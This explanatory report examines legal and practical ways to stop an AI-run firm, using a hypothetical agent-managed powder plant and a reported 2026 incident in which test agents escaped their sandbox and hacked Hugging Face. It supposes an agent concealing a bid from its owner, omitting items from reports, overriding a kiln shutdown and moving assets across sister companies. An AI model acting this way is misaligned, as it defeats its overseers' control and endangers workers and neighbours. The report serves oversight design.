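| Suspending a permit | The office that issued it, or sometimes an inspector | A breach or a danger | Immediately in some emergencies, otherwise weeks or months |
| Receivership | A court, usually at the request of a creditor, owner or regulator | Often insolvency, fraud or deadlock | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months |
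| Dissolution | The members, or a court | A decision under the operating agreement, or legal grounds | Months or years |

Pell can revoke the agent's access keys without giving anyone a reason. The developer and the cloud company can also cut Larkmoor off, but they may not know that their customer is running a furnace. If the model runs on Larkmoor's own computers, they may be unable to stop it, and someone has to go to the building. Pell also needs a list of every model and service the agent uses, or she may switch off only part of it.

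Switching off the model doesn't cancel the contracts or the payments already scheduled at the bank. Suppliers who haven't heard may also keep treating messages from Larkmoor's address as genuine. Pell should therefore first remove the agent's power to sign contracts and make payments, then write to the suppliers the same day, and leave the kiln controls running until someone can cool the kilns safely.

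A bank can stop a transfer before it goes out but often can't get the money back afterwards. Outsiders have a harder time freezing an account. Since a 1999 Supreme Court decision, US federal courts have generally refused to freeze a company's money before judgment just because a creditor fears it won't be paid. English courts are more willing to do so. Any freeze should still let the company pay for wages, power and safety work. Otherwise the eleven employees go unpaid, and some may leave when the plant most needs them.

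In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the company. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. The order binds the company, its staff and anyone who knows of it and helps the company break it. A judge can fine Larkmoor or jail Pell for contempt but can't jail the agent, so whoever wins the order should send it to the bank and the cloud company at once.

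Inspectors' powers depend on the kind of site. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order people out of the affected area. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger at a factory has to ask a court to close the factory if the employer refuses to act. Officials could therefore clear Larkmoor's mine faster than its powder plant.

Receivership is the best remedy when the plant should keep running without its present manager, because a receiver takes over the company's property and management. Larkmoor could respond by filing for bankruptcy, which pauses most creditors' claims but not regulators' enforcement of safety rules. In an ordinary US reorganisation, the existing management stays in charge unless the court appoints a trustee, so a creditor who thinks the management is an agent nobody controls should ask for one immediately.

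Dissolution is the slowest remedy, though officials could order it quickly under Delaware's draft AIC bill. A Delaware court can dissolve an ordinary LLC at a member's request if the business can no longer reasonably operate as its agreement intended, but that is hard to argue when a plant makes good powder at a profit. During winding-up, the LLC must also provide for claims likely to appear within the next ten years.

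### How regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how quickly a prepared authority can take over a firm. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on Thursday 9 March. On Friday, California's banking regulator closed the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, as receiver. On Monday, the FDIC opened a temporary bank where customers could access all their deposits. It agreed to sell most of the business to First Citizens Bank on 26 March, and the branches opened under their new owner the next day, 17 days after the closure.

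The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion, nearly a tenth of the $209 billion in assets the bank had reported at the end of 2022. The FDIC kept about $90 billion of securities and other assets to sell later, so the receivership went on long after customers had their money.

Larkmoor's creditors couldn't expect anything this fast. The FDIC has a standing legal power to take over banks, a fund to pay for it and employees whose job is to do it. No comparable body exists for cathode powder plants. The FDIC also relied on the bank's own staff, offering them 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay. An offer like that can keep current staff for a few weeks, but it can't bring back a kiln engineer who left last year.

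### Whether AI-run firms should write living wills

Since the 2008 financial crisis, US law has required the largest banks to write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. A living will identifies the services that must continue, the companies and contracts that provide them, and a way to sell or close the rest. If regulators reject a plan and the bank doesn't fix it, they can require the bank to hold more capital or restrict its growth.

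A similar plan would suit an AI-run firm in some ways. Larkmoor's could name the people who can run the kilns or cool them safely, list the agent's accounts and permissions, and specify which contracts continue after a shutdown. But banks' experience is a reason not to rely on the plan alone. In 2016, US regulators found the plans of five of the eight largest banks not credible. In 2023, Swiss authorities had a plan ready for winding up Credit Suisse but arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

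At an AI-run firm the agent would probably draft the plan, and could leave something out by mistake or on purpose. Pell should therefore hold a drill at least once a year, in which people run or safely idle the plant without the agent. If Larkmoor's line earns $2 million a year, a lost day costs about $5,500. That is a reasonable price for learning whether the staff can do tasks such as cooling a kiln, provided an outside engineer is there to step in if they can't.

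A larger difference is that banks plan for running out of money, whereas an AI-run firm could escape human control while paying every bill on time. Its creditors might then have no grounds to ask for a receiver. A loan agreement could let the lender stop advancing money and ask a court to appoint a receiver if Pell failed a yearly test of whether she could overrule the agent. The court would still decide whether to appoint one, but the lender would not have to wait for a missed payment.

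A plan of a few pages and a drill are probably enough for a firm with one plant. A full living will makes more sense for a firm that has many sites or whose customers have no other supplier.

### What the laws on frontier AI require

Several recent laws mention loss of control, but they apply to the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

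SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control of a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the law doesn't define loss of control. Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Deception must be reported even if no one is injured, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

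Little of what could go wrong at Larkmoor would meet these tests. If the agent hid the mine bid from Pell, it would be deceiving a customer, not the developer, and nobody would be hurt. If it overrode her order to shut down a kiln and a worker was burned, the incident might qualify. But the developer has to report only incidents it discovers, and SB 53 doesn't require Pell to tell the developer about them. Pell or the worker could report the burn directly to the state, which must also accept reports from the public.

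New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that it has occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so injured people can't sue under it. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the act doesn't regulate businesses that deploy AI, or ordinary users, as a separate class. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has become the third state with a frontier-AI law.

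The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also places its duties on model providers. Those that sign must always assess four risks in advance, including loss of control, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law against providers since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains.

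There are good reasons to begin with developers: they are few, they know most about their models, and a flaw in one model can affect thousands of customers. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a developer can't see whether Pell has read her contracts or can still run the kilns. Her control of Larkmoor depends on both, and these laws wouldn't require her to report either.

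The reporting rules can also miss serious incidents at AI developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A California emergency official told a hearing in August that this "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar view in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, noting that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm and the fourth depends on facts that a report is supposed to reveal.

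Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and safeguard failures even if nobody is hurt. They would also let regulators adjust the list of what must be reported and demand details, since present laws require little more than a date and a short description. To limit the burden, most reports could be periodic and confidential. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

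SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a broken promise can be a violation. This requirement may prove more useful than the law's incident reports. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, has accused OpenAI of such a violation, saying it failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

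### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws that are older and broader than SB 53. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares.

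The complaint argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and not the fault of "rogue" AI, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment that it didn't watch properly. If the court agrees, other companies will find it harder to blame their agents for acting unexpectedly. At Larkmoor, a plaintiff could argue that Pell should have expected trouble once she saw the agent omit things from its reports.

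The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI has told the state that it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later. If a leading AI developer can learn from a victim what its agents are doing, Pell should make it easy for strangers to reach her. She could start by putting a phone number on Larkmoor's website that the agent can't answer.

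In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The fact that other labs have the same problem suggests that the risk was known, which helps the state's argument, though it may also make the lawsuit seem unfair.

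The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2,500 × 2). They could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI misled. For an overseer, the orders matter more than the penalties because they could require better monitoring before the next test. But the state filed four months after the attack, so a lawsuit like this can change a company's future conduct but is too slow to stop an agent that is already doing damage.

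### Who should pay when careful owners still cause harm

California's suit leaves open who should pay when an agent injures someone despite reasonable precautions. Negligence requires the victim to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the defendant pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT's risks to the public uses both theories, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

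Suppose each Larkmoor plant has a 1% chance a year of an accident that does $10 million of damage to its neighbours. A better monitoring system would cost $50,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.7%, preventing an average of $30,000 of damage a year. A court that compared these numbers might decide that Pell could reasonably do without the system. If the accident then happened, the neighbours would bear the loss under negligence, and Larkmoor would bear it under strict liability.

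Strict liability wouldn't persuade Larkmoor to buy the system either, because paying for the occasional accident is cheaper. But it would affect how much the firm expands, because the expected bill would rise from $100,000 a year for one plant to $3 million for thirty. Under negligence, a firm that took reasonable care would expect to pay nothing, however many plants it had.

Under strict liability, the victim also doesn't have to prove what a careful person would have noticed in millions of lines of an agent's logs. One objection is that it may hold the wrong company liable. Pell can't inspect the model for hidden flaws, and the developer can't see that she has connected it to a kiln. Strict liability could also discourage useful businesses, and it does little for victims if the firm has too few assets to pay.

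Strict liability with compulsory insurance is probably the better rule for fires, toxic releases and other physical harm to outsiders, since the neighbours can do little to protect themselves. The firm could then try to recover its costs from the developer if the model was at fault. Negligence seems adequate for a mistaken order of saggars, because the supplier can check with Pell before shipping.

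### Why officials might hesitate to stop it

Officials with the legal power to close a firm may still decide that using it would do too much harm. Suppose Larkmoor has grown to thirty sites and makes 40% of the country's cathode powder. Battery makers hold three weeks of stock, and other suppliers would need six months to make up the shortfall. If a judge closed every plant at once, that would halt production at car and battery factories within a month. Their workers would blame the judge, and the government might too. Far more would depend on firms like this in the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear, where institutions no longer need people.

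The best time to reduce this dependence is before anything goes wrong. Customers can keep a second supplier and hold more stock, and a government that treats batteries as essential could require them to. A receiver could also keep the plants open, but might find that only the agent can schedule them. The receiver could then let it keep suggesting schedules for people to approve, but remove its access to money, contracts and other companies. This is safer than leaving the agent in charge, though still risky if it has lied before.

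Foreign assets are harder to reach. An American judge can order Larkmoor to bring back money from a foreign bank, but the bank may wait for an order from its own country's courts. This can take years. After the fraud at Stanford International Bank in Antigua, a US court appointed a receiver in February 2009, and Antigua appointed its own liquidators. English courts recognised the Antiguan liquidators instead of the American receiver, and the two sides didn't settle on how to cooperate until 2013. Many countries now have laws for cooperation in cross-border insolvencies, but these help mainly when a company can't pay its debts.

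A court order against one company may also leave its sister companies free to keep operating. If the same agent runs a separate LLC that owns the mine, a receiver for the powder plant doesn't automatically control the mine. Courts respect the separation between companies unless someone shows a good reason to disregard it, such as fraud. A lender can avoid some of this trouble by requiring every company the agent manages to join the loan agreement, so that a failed control test at one gives the lender rights over all of them. The agent should also have separate passwords for each company. Otherwise, after someone regains control of one company, the agent may still be able to move the same assets through another.

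### Larkmoor at one site and at thirty

The steps for stopping Larkmoor are similar at both sizes, but the number of people they need is very different.

| Step | One site | Thirty sites |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new contracts and payments | Pell and one bank, within hours | Dozens of accounts and several companies, within a day if someone has kept a list |
| Make the kilns safe | 4 trained operators, to have one on duty at all times | 120 trained operators |
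| Warn counterparties | A day of emails and phone calls | Thousands of notices, and court orders in several countries |
| Decide who runs the firm next | Pell, or a manager she hires | A receiver with a team of engineers |
| Close the plants if nobody can run them | Eleven people lose their jobs and customers buy elsewhere | Battery factories run short after about three weeks |

At one site, Pell could do most of this in a day. She would ask the bank to block the agent's login, bring in an outside engineer to supervise the kilns, and then revoke the agent's remaining access. If nobody could take over production for a year, she would lose about $2 million in profit. Because the person who can stop Larkmoor fastest also has the most to lose by doing so, the bank and the county need powers of their own.

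Switching off all thirty sites at once could do more harm than the agent has done so far. A receiver might first block new leases, loans and equipment orders, then take over the plants one at a time, starting with the most dangerous. If one team can take over a plant each week, the job takes 30 weeks. If the agent keeps opening a new plant every two weeks, it takes 60, because the team has 60 plants to take over. Blocking growth first needs cooperation from banks and builders rather than 120 people who can run a kiln, and it would save the receiver 30 weeks.
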